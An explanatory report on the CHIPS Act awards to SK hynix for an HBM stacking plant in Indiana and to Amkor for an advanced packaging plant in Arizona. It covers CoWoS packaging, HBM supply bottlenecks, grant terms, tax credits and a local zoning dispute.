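# The CHIPS Act awards to SK hynix and Amkor for high-bandwidth memory and advanced chip packaging

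## How AI accelerators are packaged, and why packaging limits their supply

In December 2024 the US Department of Commerce awarded the South Korean memory maker SK hynix up to $458 million for a plant in West Lafayette, Indiana, and the US packaging company Amkor up to $407 million for a plant in Peoria, Arizona. The awards were made under the CHIPS and Science Act, a 2022 law that subsidizes chip manufacturing in the United States. Both plants will carry out late steps in making AI accelerators, the processors that train and run AI models. Companies now do most of that work in East Asia.

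### From wafer to package

Chipmakers form the circuits for many chips at once on a wafer, a thin silicon disc usually 300 mm across. This stage is called front-end fabrication. A saw then cuts the wafer into dies, which are individual unpackaged chips. A bare die is fragile, and its contacts are far too small for a circuit board, so a packager mounts it on a base with larger contacts, protects it and tests it.

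For most of the chip industry's history, one package held one die. An AI accelerator needs several, because its logic dies, which do the arithmetic, can work only as fast as memory supplies them with data. DRAM, the standard working memory of computers, usually sits centimetres from the processor and delivers data too slowly for an accelerator. High-bandwidth memory (HBM) is also DRAM, but the memory maker stacks the dies on a base die, connects them with vertical metal links called through-silicon vias, and supplies the stack for mounting right beside the processor.

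Each HBM stack has more than a thousand data connections. Conventional packaging cannot fit that many into so small a space, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Components Explorer* (2026). Accelerators therefore use an interposer, a thin wiring layer on which the logic dies and HBM stacks sit side by side. This arrangement, called 2.5D packaging, is one kind of advanced packaging, the general term for joining dies so closely that they work almost as one chip.

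TSMC, the Taiwanese company that fabricates most of the world's leading-edge logic chips, also owns the dominant 2.5D packaging methods, a family it calls CoWoS (Chip on Wafer on Substrate). Amkor and its competitors are outsourced semiconductor assembly and test companies (OSATs), which package and test chips that other firms have made. The Commerce Department bases its case for the Arizona award on the need for 2.5D packaging. NIST's project page, *Amkor Technology, Inc. (Arizona)*, describes 2.5D packaging as the final step in making AI chips and the lack of it as "a significant chokepoint".

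### CoWoS step by step

Epoch AI estimates in a second analysis that, for an accelerator with two logic dies and eight HBM stacks, TSMC fabricates the logic dies about 16 weeks before the finished product ships, and CoWoS packaging takes place about 8 weeks before. The HBM has to arrive in time for the CoWoS packaging.

TSMC first makes the interposer, which in the original version of CoWoS is a silicon wafer with no transistors on it. TSMC etches narrow holes into the silicon and fills them with copper to form through-silicon vias, then builds layers of fine copper wiring on top. It prints this wiring with the same kind of lithography machine used to print chips. The machine can expose an area of at most 26 by 33 mm (about 858 mm²) at a time, called a reticle field. A larger interposer needs several exposures, and the wiring has to line up across the seams.

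In the next step, called "chip on wafer," machines place the logic dies and HBM stacks, which have passed their own tests, face down on the interposer wafer. Heat then melts the micro-bumps, which are tiny solder joints. A package like Nvidia's H200 or B200 has tens of thousands of them, according to AI Infra's *Advanced Packaging*. Resin fills the gaps around the joints, and a molding compound covers the parts. TSMC grinds down the back of the wafer until the copper vias show, adds larger solder bumps there, and saws the wafer into separate modules.

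The packager then mounts each module on a substrate, a small multilayer circuit board that spreads the connections far enough apart for a server board to use. The packager also attaches a lid or a stiffening frame and puts solder balls on the underside. Large, expensive test machines then run the finished package to find faults that appeared during assembly.

CoWoS comes in three versions, which differ in the interposer:

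- CoWoS-S uses a single piece of silicon. It gives the finest wiring across the whole area, but large pieces of thin silicon are costly and crack or warp easily.
- CoWoS-R replaces the silicon with layers of polymer and copper. This organic interposer is cheaper and more flexible, with coarser wiring.
- CoWoS-L also has an organic layer, with small silicon bridges inside it at the places where two dies need dense connections.

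The bridge version, CoWoS-L, allows large packages without one large piece of silicon. In a September 2026 item on the electronics trade site I-Connect007, the market research firm TrendForce forecast that CoWoS-L would remain the mainstream packaging for AI chips through 2028. Intel's rival method, EMIB, puts the silicon bridges in the substrate and needs no separate interposer.

A fault at this stage costs far more than a fault on a bare die. Once the solder and resin have set, a packager cannot practically replace one bad part, so a single failed joint can scrap two good logic dies and eight good HBM stacks. If each of the ten attachments succeeds 99% of the time, only about 90% of packages work. To get 98% of packages right, each attachment has to succeed about 99.8% of the time. TSMC's CoWoS yields, the share of packages that work, now exceed 98%, according to *TSMC CoWoS yields top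 98% as capacity expands* (Chen, 2026) in the Taiwanese trade paper DIGITIMES. At that yield, a packager would still scrap up to 20 of every thousand such packages, and with them 40 logic dies and 160 HBM stacks. A new packaging line with a 90% yield would scrap 100, which gives accelerator designers a strong reason to stay with a packager that has already proved its process.

### How larger packages use up capacity

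Analysts count CoWoS capacity in wafers per month, so the number of accelerators depends on how many interposers fit on a wafer. A 300 mm wafer has an area of π × 150², or about 70,700 mm². An interposer of 3.3 reticle fields covers about 2,830 mm². The wafer's area is slightly less than 25 times that, so at most 24 whole interposers could fit. Fewer fit in practice because rectangular interposers leave gaps around the edge of a round wafer. If the interposers are square, sit in straight rows and stay clear of a 3 mm rim, 17 fit.

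Interposers have since grown. TSMC's chief executive, C.C. Wei, told investors in October 2026 that packages of 5 reticle fields were in mass production and that versions of 9 and 14 were in development, according to the Chinese-language transcript from 张, in *台积电法说会*. The same arithmetic for those sizes gives:

| Interposer size (reticle fields) | Area | Most that fit by area alone | Squares in straight rows |
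|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3 | 2,830 mm² | 24 | 17 |
| 5 | 4,290 mm² | 16 | 12 |
| 9 | 7,720 mm² | 9 | 5 |
| 14 | 12,010 mm² | 5 | 3 |

Enlarging the package from 3.3 to 5 reticle fields means TSMC needs about 40% more wafers to package the same number of accelerators. Each larger accelerator also holds more logic and memory, so the loss in total computing power is smaller than the loss in units. But the area at the wafer's edge is still wasted, and the waste gets worse as packages grow. At 14 reticle fields, only three square packages would fit on a wafer, covering barely half of it. To reduce this waste, TSMC plans to replace the round wafer with a rectangular panel, a technology it calls CoPoS. The technology site Live in the Future puts volume production in 2028 or 2029.

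### How much capacity there is, and who gets it

TSMC does not publish its CoWoS capacity, so all available figures are estimates. Epoch AI's figures for the past three years rely on numbers from TrendForce and the industry site SemiWiki. Two recent estimates for the end of 2026 agree fairly well. TrendForce (2026), reporting what institutional investors told Taiwan's *Economic Daily News* in June, gave 120,000 to 140,000 wafers a month, and AsiaAI.FYI's *TSMC's CoWoS Shortage* (2026), based on a Taiwanese news report from September, gave 130,000. Figures for later years are weaker. Chen (2026), in *TSMC CoWoS output reportedly to reach at least 200K wafers in 2027*, described the 2027 figure as market talk.

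| Date | Estimated TSMC CoWoS capacity, wafers per month | Source |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2023 | 13,000–16,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2024 | 35,000–40,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2025 | 65,000–75,000 | Epoch AI |
| End of 2026 | 120,000–140,000 | TrendForce; AsiaAI.FYI |
| 2027 | at least 200,000 | Chen |
| 2028 | 260,000 | AsiaAI.FYI |

By these figures, capacity grew between four and six times in two years, then nearly doubled in 2026. The investors cited in TrendForce's report expected OSATs to add 50,000 to 60,000 wafers a month, bringing the industry total to almost 200,000.

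Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia, Google, AMD and Amazon together used nearly all of TSMC's CoWoS output in late 2024 and early 2025, and roughly 80–85% after TSMC expanded. Another Epoch AI analysis puts their share for the whole of 2025 at over 90%. Nvidia is by far the largest of the four customers. The Machine Behind AI, an anonymous online guide, repeats a report that Nvidia secured more than 60% of capacity for 2025 and 2026, though the figure warrants some caution. Morgan Stanley expects AMD's share to rise and Nvidia's to fall in 2027 as demand grows for the processors behind AI agents (Yang, 2026, *TSMC packaging shift could boost AMD CoWoS share and trim Nvidia's allocation*).

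This expansion has not ended the CoWoS shortage. In June the investors TrendForce cited put the shortfall at around 20% of demand and expected it to halve by the end of 2026. A month later Wei sounded much less hopeful. Asked about competition from Intel's newest version of EMIB, he said TSMC's packaging capacity was "so tight that now it limits my customers' growth" (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). He welcomed the competition because packages that Intel assembles can still contain TSMC logic dies, and front-end wafers bring in most of TSMC's revenue. Companies often talk up demand for their products, but seldom by welcoming a competitor, so his statement is better evidence than most. *TSMC 3nm, 2nm, and CoWoS stay tight* (Chen, 2026) reported that CoWoS was still in short supply in September.

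### Is packaging the bottleneck?

An accelerator needs logic dies, HBM and packaging, so the scarcest of the three limits output. Suppose a quarter's supply of logic dies is enough for 1.2 million accelerators, packaging for 1.1 million and HBM for 1 million. Then only 1 million accelerators can be made, and a new packaging line adds none until HBM supply grows. A new packaging plant therefore raises output only if packaging is the scarcest input when the plant opens.

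The scarcest input has changed several times. According to Epoch AI, packaging was the main constraint in late 2024 and early 2025, and HBM replaced it during 2025 as CoWoS capacity grew. In January 2026, TSMC's managers said in answer to a question about electricity supply that the main bottleneck for AI was TSMC's own wafers, according to StatementDog's *台積電 ADR (TSM) 2025 Q4 法說會逐字稿*, a Chinese summary of the earnings call. On a call in July, Wei described packaging as a limit on customers and said of leading-edge wafers that "the gap is very big". In late 2026 several inputs seem to be short at once, and probably nobody outside the companies can rank them with confidence.

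#### Leading-edge logic

Until recently, logic was the easiest of the three inputs to get. Epoch AI estimates that the four big designers used only about 11–12% of the world's advanced logic wafers in 2025. Phones, PCs and networking equipment use chips from the same production lines, so an accelerator designer who wanted more wafers could outbid a phone maker. AI already takes almost all CoWoS and HBM output, so more supply of either has to come from new capacity.

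That cushion is shrinking because Nvidia's Rubin generation moves to TSMC's 3-nanometer process, where it competes with other large buyers, and because AI agents are also raising demand for ordinary server processors, according to TSMC. New fabs take years to build. On the schedule Wei gave in October, additional 3-nanometer plants are due to start volume production in Taiwan in the first half of 2027, in Arizona in the third quarter of 2027, and in Japan and at a second Taiwanese site in 2028. Packaging can grow faster once a building is ready, because CoWoS equipment takes seven to nine months or more to arrive, according to Chen's July report. If AI demand keeps rising, logic is therefore likely to be a tighter limit than packaging for at least part of the next few years.

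#### High-bandwidth memory

There is a strong case that HBM is the tighter constraint. All three suppliers, SK hynix, Samsung and Micron, had effectively sold out by May 2026, and Epoch AI expected the shortage to last through 2027. One reason for the shortage is that each accelerator now carries more memory. Nvidia's H200 has 141 GB of HBM, and the later B300 has 288 GB. By the end of 2025, HBM made up about two-thirds of what the four designers spent on chip components.

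Memory makers do not expect the shortage to ease soon. SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said at the Indiana groundbreaking in August 2026 that memory supply would stay tight through the end of 2030, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Breaks Ground on Indiana Packaging Plant, Eyes HBM4E by 3Q29* (2026). Chey Tae-won, who chairs the parent group, said customers wanted 60% to 100% more AI memory from the company in 2027 than in 2026. SK hynix benefits when buyers expect a long shortage, so the 2030 date calls for some caution. The sold-out order books of three competing firms are stronger evidence that supply is short.

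A shortage of HBM can come from too few DRAM wafers, which are made in front-end fabrication, or from too few lines for stacking the dies and testing the stacks. The difference matters for a plant that only stacks and packages, because its lines would be partly idle without enough DRAM dies. The public evidence points mainly to a shortage of wafers. According to Epoch AI, large customers have reportedly offered to pay for new SK hynix production lines and for extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print circuits on wafers and are not used in stacking. Kwak's forecast was also about memory in general, and ordinary DRAM needs no stacking. This evidence doesn't rule out a shortage of stacking lines as well, and SK hynix is spending more than $4 billion on a stacking and packaging plant in Indiana.

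#### Substrates, testers and people

There is less evidence on substrates. The fine layers of a substrate for a large processor use an insulating film called ABF, and supply is tight enough that AI and memory customers are signing multi-year contracts, according to Borecraft's *The AI bottleneck is spreading from chips to substrates, glass, and power*. An analyst on TSMC's October call also listed ABF as a possible constraint, along with HBM and packaging. Neither source quantifies the shortfall, so substrates look like a real concern, but nobody has yet shown that they are what limits accelerator supply.

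In July, Wei said testing machines were also in short supply. Some customers' products now need more testing, and TSMC has had to shift money toward these machines. TSMC planned to spend 10% to 20% of its 2026 capital budget of $60–64 billion, or $6 billion to about $13 billion, on packaging, testing, mask making and other items combined. Wei said the company keeps the range wide so that it can buy whichever tools are the bottleneck at the time.

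Skilled workers may be the scarcest input over a decade. In *Scaling Limits to AI Chip Production*, Negele, Heim and Ruschhaupt studied how far AI chip manufacturing could grow by 2034. They found that a shortage of skilled workers would probably keep cumulative computing below 10^36 operations, but they still considered a large expansion of production plausible.

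## How the awards pay out, and how much of the cost they cover

The Commerce Department pays SK hynix and Amkor their grants in installments as they build their plants and start production. It calls this money "direct funding" and states each amount as a maximum. Both companies can also claim a federal tax credit, which will probably be worth much more than the grants.

### From application to final award

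Both companies applied under the CHIPS program's funding opportunity for commercial fabrication facilities, which also covers packaging plants. The U.S. Department of Commerce first judged each full application on its merits, then offered the applicant a preliminary memorandum of terms, a non-binding agreement on the proposed amount and form of the award. Due diligence and further negotiation follow, so the final terms can differ, according to the department's *Biden-Harris Administration Announces Preliminary Terms with Amkor Technology*. The department announced Amkor's memorandum on July 26, 2024, and Amkor's final award on December 20. It announced SK hynix's memorandum on August 6 and SK hynix's final award on December 19.

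| | SK hynix | Amkor |
|---|---|---|
| Grant in the preliminary memorandum | up to $450 million | up to $400 million |
| Grant in the final award | up to $458 million | up to $407 million |
| Workforce funding | $8 million | $7 million |
| Loans in the preliminary memorandum | up to $500 million | about $200 million |
| Loans in the final award | up to $500 million | none announced |

Workforce funding almost certainly explains why both grants rose. NIST, the Commerce Department agency that houses the CHIPS office, lists $8 million for workforce programs on its project page *SK hynix (Indiana)* and $7 million on its page for Amkor. Those amounts exactly match the two increases.

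Only SK hynix seems to have kept its loan. NIST included up to $500 million in loans when it announced the company's final award. It announced Amkor's award a day later without mentioning a loan, so the $200 million loan in Amkor's memorandum was probably dropped during negotiations. SK hynix's *Amendment No. 2 to Form F-1* (2026), the July draft of its prospectus for a US share sale, puts the company's loan at up to $570 million. NIST's project page still lists $500 million, and the reason for the difference is unclear.

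A loan is worth far less to a company than a grant of the same size, because the company has to pay it back. If the government lent SK hynix $500 million at one percentage point below the market rate, the company would save $5 million a year.

### Payment by milestone

The department pays the grants as each company completes construction, technology, production and commercial milestones. The award announcements do not list the actual milestones or the sum attached to each, but a construction milestone might be finishing a building, and a commercial milestone might be signing a customer. The companies must also file financial and progress reports.

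This arrangement protects the government if a company abandons its project early, but the company has to find most of the money first. Amkor expected to spend $2.5 billion to $3.0 billion on capital projects in 2026, more than six times its grant. Spending in Arizona was the main reason for the increase from 2025. Amkor planned to pay for this from its own cash and, if necessary, by borrowing.

The best evidence on payments so far is Amkor Technology's *Form 10-Q* (2026), the quarterly report it filed with US regulators on April 28. Sixteen months after the award, Amkor had received no CHIPS grant money. Its balance sheet for the end of March lists $25.3 million in grants receivable and $59.3 million in investment tax credits receivable. Amkor expects to collect these sums, and its accounting rules let it record them once it is reasonably sure of meeting the conditions. The $25.3 million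 may not all be CHIPS money, because Amkor also receives state and local incentives and does not break the figures down by government. Even if it were all CHIPS money, it would be about 6% of the award.

SK hynix had probably received little or nothing by July 2026. The company wrote in its draft prospectus that it "may receive" the grant and loans after meeting certain milestones, and it did not hold its groundbreaking until late August. It has also moved its target for mass production from the second half of 2028 to the second half of 2029, which would delay any payment tied to production.

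### The grants as a share of cost

When the department made the awards, the grants covered about 12% of SK hynix's planned spending and about 20% of Amkor's. SK hynix's share has barely changed, with the company now putting its investment at more than $4 billion (SK hynix, 2026). Amkor's share has fallen sharply because the company raised its budget to $7 billion and then, in September 2026, to about $12 billion, while its grant stayed the same.

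| Project budget | Grant as share of budget | Tax credit at 35% if all spending qualified |
|---|---|---|
| SK hynix, $3.87 billion (at the award) | 11.8% | $1.35 billion |
| SK hynix, over $4 billion (2026) | under 11.5% | over $1.4 billion |
| Amkor, $2 billion (at the award) | 20.4% | $0.7 billion |
| Amkor, $7 billion | 5.8% | $2.45 billion |
| Amkor, $12 billion (2026) | 3.4% | $4.2 billion |

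NIST's page on the Arizona project lists expected capital spending of $1.7 billion, so the grant would cover 24% of the original project. The $2 billion figure comes from the award announcement and may include costs that NIST leaves out.

### The investment tax credit

The CHIPS Act also created an investment tax credit for building and equipping chip plants. The credit is a percentage of a company's qualifying investment, and companies do not have to compete for it. The rate was 25% when the department made the two awards, and both companies had signaled that they would claim the credit; NIST's August 2024 announcement includes SK hynix's intention to do so. Congress raised the rate to 35% in the One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025, and Amkor reports that it is eligible for the higher rate.

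The last column of the table above shows upper limits, because some spending will not qualify for the credit. But Amkor needs only about $1.2 billion of qualifying investment for the credit to exceed its $407 million grant, and SK hynix needs about $1.3 billion, a third of its original budget, to pass the same point. Congress's increase in the credit rate is worth up to $700 million on Amkor's $7 billion project, so Amkor may gain more from the increase alone than from the Commerce Department's grant.

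A project must begin construction by the end of 2026 to qualify. *US chip curbs on China complicate SK Hynix's US$45 billion NAND plan* (Wang, 2026) reports that the deadline was already putting pressure on a separate SK hynix plan for New York. The Indiana plant should meet it, since SK hynix broke ground there in August. Amkor was already building the first phase of its Arizona campus in the spring.

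The second phase in Arizona is less certain to qualify for the tax credit. According to Amkor Technology's announcement, construction should begin in late 2027, which is about a year too late if the tax authorities treat the phase as a separate project. It might qualify if they treat the whole campus as one project that is already under way. Amkor describes the campus as "designed from the outset as a multi-phase project," which fits that reading, but the announcement does not mention the credit. The second phase added about $5 billion to the budget, so a 35% credit on that amount would be worth about $1.75 billion, more than four times the grant.

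State and local governments are contributing too. Amkor describes their incentives for the Arizona plant as smaller than the federal award, with similar conditions.

### Conditions on the money

SK hynix's draft prospectus summarizes the conditions that the department set for CHIPS grants in 2023. For ten years, a recipient may not materially expand its chip manufacturing capacity in China or another "country of concern," and it faces limits on joint research and technology licensing with certain foreign organizations. Recipients also have to:

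- limit share buybacks
- share certain excess profits with the US government
- provide affordable child care for workers
- give the government information about their management and technology

The China rule matters most to SK hynix, which has several manufacturing sites there, including one in Dalian that makes NAND flash, the memory used for long-term storage in phones and data centers. SK hynix's sales subsidiaries in China brought in 24% of its revenue in the first quarter of 2026. Accepting a $458 million grant for Indiana therefore restricts a much larger business in China. Amkor also packages and tests chips in China, but it has factories in eight other countries outside the United States where it could expand instead.

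For now, US export controls probably limit SK hynix in China more tightly than the terms of the grant do. The company had a general authorization to send American equipment to its Chinese plants until Washington replaced it with annual approvals at the end of 2025. SK hynix obtained a license for 2026, but Wang reported that by November the US government was withholding approval for equipment the company needed in Dalian. In early December, its US subsidiary Solidigm gave up its option to lease land for two NAND plants in New York, according to *SK Hynix scraps $45 billion New York chip plan* (Ma, 2026), an article in the Chinese state newspaper *Global Times* that cites Reuters. SK hynix had wanted to expand in Dalian partly to help pay for its US expansion. Depending on its size, the Dalian expansion could also have conflicted with the ten-year rule. The New York plants were separate from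 the Indiana project and would not have made HBM.

The limit on buybacks has had little effect on Amkor so far. Amkor had no announced buyback program in early 2026, and it spent more than its operations brought in during the first quarter. Profit sharing could become a significant expense for SK hynix if the memory shortage lasts, though the Indiana plant has no profits to share yet. SK hynix's annual profit more than doubled in 2025, to 42.9 trillion won, or about $28 billion at the exchange rate in the prospectus.

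The government can audit Amkor's compliance with these terms, and an audit can lead it to change or end the award. Amkor warns investors that the department could reduce the grant or claw back money it has already paid. The department has paid nothing yet, so it has nothing to claw back, and its main leverage for now is withholding payment.

### Equity stakes and tariffs since 2025

The Trump administration inherited both awards in January 2025. In March it created the United States Investment Accelerator, an office within the Commerce Department that now runs the CHIPS programs. The department then began asking companies for ownership stakes in return for support. It took a stake in Intel in August 2025, largely by converting grants it had already promised, and in July 2026 it sought stakes in seven more companies.

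There is no sign that the department had converted either award into equity by mid-2026. In April, Amkor still described its award as up to $407 million in direct funding under the December 2024 agreement. The number of shares Amkor had issued rose by only 1.3 million between the end of 2024 and March 2026, while $407 million would have bought about 9 million at early 2026 prices. In July, SK hynix still described its award as a grant and loans. The higher loan figure in its prospectus could reflect an amendment, although the grant is unchanged.

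The companies could still be pressed to accept new terms. SK hynix tells investors that Congress could amend or end the CHIPS Act and that the Indiana project might stop meeting the act's requirements. Wang (2026) reports in *US chip investment push puts ownership at center* that the US government was also pressing South Korea for more chip investment in September 2026, as the two governments prepared to choose the first project under a $200 billion Korean investment commitment.

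Tariffs give foreign chipmakers another reason to build in the United States. In August 2025 and again in January 2026, the administration threatened a 100% tariff on imported semiconductors that would exempt companies that commit to building and investing in the country. In early September 2026, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said a broad chip tariff was still planned and would exempt companies that commit to US manufacturing, according to Law360's *Lutnick Says Semiconductor Tariffs Coming, With Carveouts*.

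A tariff exemption could easily be worth more than a grant. At a rate of 100%, the duty on $458 million of imported chips would equal SK hynix's whole award, and the company's US sales subsidiaries brought in almost two-thirds of its revenue in early 2026. Those sales overstate its exposure to the tariff, because an HBM stack sold to an American chip designer usually goes to Taiwan for CoWoS packaging and reaches the United States inside a finished accelerator. The value of an exemption would depend on how the tariff treats chips inside other products, and on whether a packaging plant is enough of a commitment to qualify.

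### Did the grants bring the plants to the United States?

A subsidy changes nothing if the company would have built the same plant without it. When the department announced Amkor's award, Giel Rutten, the company's chief executive at the time, said that "this milestone would not have been possible" without the support of the department and other public partners. His statement does not establish that Amkor needed the subsidy to build the plant, because he had good reason to be gracious and may have been referring to the funding agreement itself.

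Amkor's finances are better evidence that the money mattered. Packaging is a low-margin business, and Amkor's operating margin was only 6% in the first quarter of 2026. The full grant equals almost five times that quarter's profit. Amkor also has factories across Asia, and its subsidiaries in Singapore and Vietnam pay reduced tax rates, so it has good reason to compare governments' offers before choosing a site. In 2024 it could expect the grant and the 25% credit together to cover up to 45% of the cost of a $2 billion plant.

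Amkor has multiplied the budget of its Arizona project by six with no announced increase in the grant. It attributes the latest expansion to customer commitments that had outgrown the first phase, which suggests that demand would eventually have supported a US plant even without the grant. But Amkor decided to expand after the tax credit had risen and tariffs had been threatened, and when the first phase was already under way. The grant may have helped to start a project that then grew for other reasons.

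The case that the grant was decisive is much weaker for SK hynix. The company made a profit of about $77 million a day in 2025, so the grant equals about six days of profit. In July 2026 it was preparing to sell new shares worth about $28 billion at the market price, some 60 times the grant. It had also announced the Indiana plant in April 2024, four months before its preliminary memorandum (Purdue University, *U.S. Department of Commerce announces $450M grant and $500M loan*, 2024). This timing is only limited evidence that the grant wasn't decisive, because the CHIPS Act had been in force since 2022 and SK hynix could already expect support when it chose Indiana.

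SK hynix clearly had the money to build the plant, but it could have built it in South Korea, where it is already building another advanced packaging plant, in Cheongju, and expects to finish construction by the end of 2027. It most likely chose Indiana because of the tax credit, the grant, Purdue's researchers and graduates, and the wish to stay on good terms with American customers and the US government. The grant was probably a small factor for SK hynix, but Amkor's grant may well have been decisive for its original $2 billion plant.

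## SK hynix in West Lafayette: stacking Korean memory dies into HBM

SK hynix will make DRAM wafers in South Korea and ship them to Indiana, where it will stack, package and test the dies to produce finished HBM. The company is the largest HBM supplier, with 58% of the market by revenue in early 2026, compared with 21% each for Samsung and Micron, according to Cai and Yang of Reuters. The Indiana plant will be the first to produce HBM in the United States.

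SK hynix calls the future product "Made in USA" HBM, but only the last stages of production will take place in the United States. Factories in Korea will make all the circuits that store data. Under US Federal Trade Commission rules, a product can carry an unqualified "Made in USA" label only if "all or virtually all" of it is American, and a stack of Korean dies would almost certainly fail that test.

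Wafers are small, light and very valuable, so shipping them across the Pacific adds little to their cost. Moving a fab is much harder. SK hynix's Korean fabs have experienced engineers and nearby suppliers, and a new fab takes a lot of time and money to reach the same yields, as Moon explains in *Why SK hynix's 'Made in USA' HBM starts in Korea* (2026). In August 2026 the company approved 35.2 trillion won (about $25 billion) for a DRAM fab in Yongin, South Korea, roughly six times the cost of the Indiana plant.

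Stacking is still chip manufacturing, with cleanrooms and hazardous chemicals. Mark Lundstrom, Purdue University's chief semiconductor officer, said in the university's 2025 interview *Purdue's semiconductor leader* that SK hynix officials estimate the plant will use about 20% of the processes in a full chip fab.

### How HBM is stacked

The DRAM fab usually does the first step. After forming the transistors, it adds thousands of through-silicon vias to the wafer, much as TSMC does for an interposer. The vias take up space that could hold memory cells, which is one reason HBM needs more wafer area per gigabyte than ordinary DRAM.

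The packager then adds tiny solder bumps, attaches the wafer to a stiff carrier and thins it from the back to expose the vias. The HBM4 standard limits a whole stack to about 775 micrometres, the thickness of one standard wafer, so in a stack of 16 DRAM dies and a base die, each die and its joint get about 45 micrometres. Silicon that thin bends easily, and a warped die may not touch the one below it at every bump. SK hynix describes the Indiana work only as stacking, packaging and testing, so it is unclear whether the thinning will happen there or in Korea.

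Machines next place the good DRAM dies on top of a base die. The base die carries signals between the stack and the processor and contains circuits for testing the memory, but it stores no data for the processor. SK hynix used to make its own base dies, but for HBM4 it turned to TSMC, whose logic processes allow faster and more efficient circuits. The Indiana plant will therefore probably need base dies from TSMC as well as wafers from Korea.

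The three HBM makers have used two main methods to join the dies and fill the gaps between them:

- SK hynix uses mass-reflow molded underfill (MR-MUF). It sets the dies in place, heats the whole stack so that all the solder joints melt together, and then injects a liquid compound that fills the gaps and encases the stack.
- Samsung and Micron have mostly used a non-conductive film. They lay the film on each die, then press and heat the dies one at a time. The film softens and fills the gap as the solder melts.

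MR-MUF is faster because one round of heating makes many joints, and its compound carries heat away better than the film does. The film method has an advantage in tall stacks, because the pressure holds each thin die flat while its joints form. With MR-MUF, dies can warp in the heat, and the liquid can leave air pockets in very narrow gaps.

Hybrid bonding may eventually replace both methods. It joins copper pads on one die directly to copper pads on the next, with no solder and no gap to fill. Stacks could then be thinner, run cooler and have more connections. But the surfaces have to be extremely smooth, and one speck of dust can keep two dies apart. The Korean newspaper Herald Economy expects the Indiana plant's main products to be HBM4E and HBM5, the next two generations after HBM4, according to TrendForce's *SK hynix Reportedly Breaks Ground on First U.S. Advanced Packaging Plant* (2026).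 If SK hynix adopts hybrid bonding for either one, the plant will need different bonding machines and probably a cleaner production line.

Tests before stacking keep bad dies out of the stack, and tests afterward run the finished stack at full speed and at high temperature. Testing needs a lot of room. At P&T7, a packaging plant SK hynix is building in the Korean city of Cheongju, wafer testing will occupy about 90,000 of the 150,000 square metres of cleanroom.

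### Why small bonding faults are expensive

A stack of 12 DRAM dies on a base die has 12 bonds, and a serious fault in any of them can ruin the stack. The arithmetic is the same as for CoWoS packages, here with an illustrative success rate of 99% for each bond:

| DRAM dies in the stack | Stacks that work | DRAM dies lost per 1,000 stacks started |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 0.99^12, about 89% | about 1,360 |
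| 16 | 0.99^16, about 85% | about 2,380 |

To get 95% of 16-die stacks right, each bond would have to succeed about 99.7% of the time. These figures are illustrative, because SK hynix keeps its actual yields secret. Real stacks also have spare connections that can replace some faulty ones.

SK hynix might prefer to start a new plant with a product it already knows well, because every failed stack in Indiana would waste a dozen or more good Korean dies at a time when memory is scarce. The company plans to begin with HBM4E, which it was already developing in 2026 and will probably have been making in Korea for some time by 2029.

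### How large the plant will be

SK hynix's chief executive, Kwak Noh-Jung, said the plant would be able to process several hundred thousand DRAM wafers a year, according to The Investor's *SK weighs further US expansion beyond Indiana*. This figure counts wafers arriving from Korea, and the number of HBM stacks made from them will depend on die size, stack height and yield.

If the plant processes 300,000 wafers a year and gets 400 usable dies from each, it will have 120 million dies, enough for 10 million stacks of 12. That would supply roughly 1.25 million accelerators with eight stacks each, before any losses in stacking. The 400 dies per wafer is an assumption, and future accelerators may need more stacks, so the true number could easily be half that.

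The Indiana plant will produce a substantial amount of HBM, but SK hynix is building much more packaging capacity in South Korea. One Korean plant alone, P&T7, will have about three times as many workers as the Indiana plant and a far larger cleanroom.

| | West Lafayette | P&T7, Cheongju |
|---|---|---|
| Investment | over $4 billion | about 19 trillion won ($13 billion) |
| Land | about 540,000 m² | about 230,000 m² |
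| Floor area | about 40,000 m² in the 2025 plan | about 150,000 m² of cleanroom alone |
| Staff | about 1,000 | about 3,000 |
| Planned completion | cleanroom in October 2028 | test lines in October 2027, packaging lines in February 2028 |

The Indiana plant was one of at least nine that SK hynix was planning or building in mid-2026, most of them in South Korea, according to Indianapolis Business Journal's *SK Hynix $3.87B plant construction underway amid surging chip demand*. The Indiana site is more than twice the size of P&T7's, which would give SK hynix room to expand.

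### The delay and the zoning dispute

In April 2024, SK hynix announced plans to invest $3.87 billion in the project. Mass production was to begin in the second half of 2028, according to Purdue University's *SK hynix announces semiconductor advanced packaging investment in Purdue Research Park*. Construction began in April 2026. By the formal groundbreaking on August 27, the budget had risen to more than $4 billion and the planned start of mass production had moved to the second half of 2029. TrendForce and The Investor both give the third quarter of that year.

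SK hynix does not seem to have explained the delay publicly. It had once hoped to be in mass production in the second half of 2028, but now expects to complete the cleanroom in October of that year. The nine months or more between completing the cleanroom and the new start of mass production would give it time to install machines, make trial stacks and have customers test them. The original schedule may have left too little time for this work.

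A dispute over the site probably delayed the project somewhat as well. SK hynix had first considered a plot of about 90 acres in the Purdue Research Park. It later preferred a 121-acre plot several hundred yards away, partly for the extra room to expand, but the city had zoned that land for housing. In March 2025 the area's planning commission voted 9–5 to recommend against rezoning the land for industry.

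Residents objected to the risk of chemical accidents, and to traffic, noise and the effect on house prices. More than 2,700 people signed a petition. Some of the most influential critics were Purdue semiconductor researchers who lived nearby. One of them, Vijay Raghunathan, told the commission that packaging was as complex as chipmaking and involved dozens of extremely hazardous chemicals. Lundstrom replied that much larger fabs had operated near homes in Oregon, Texas and Arizona for decades, and that the critics were experts in subjects such as chip design, not manufacturing. His point about their expertise was fair, but he was hardly neutral, since he had helped to recruit SK hynix.

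The city council approved the rezoning 6–3 in May 2025 after a seven-hour meeting (Indianapolis Business Journal, *SK Hynix project wins key zoning approval after community uproar*). SK hynix and the Purdue Research Foundation had warned that a refusal would make them restart site selection and could endanger the federal funding. But weeks earlier, company officials had said they would return to the first plot if the council refused, so the warning may have overstated the danger. Indiana had also offered up to $700 million in incentives, more than the federal grant.

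The foundation and SK hynix had intended a neighbouring 90-acre plot for suppliers' factories, but to win approval they agreed to limit it to offices and research. More than 100 suppliers were discussing a move to West Lafayette in August 2026, and any that need industrial land will have to find it elsewhere.

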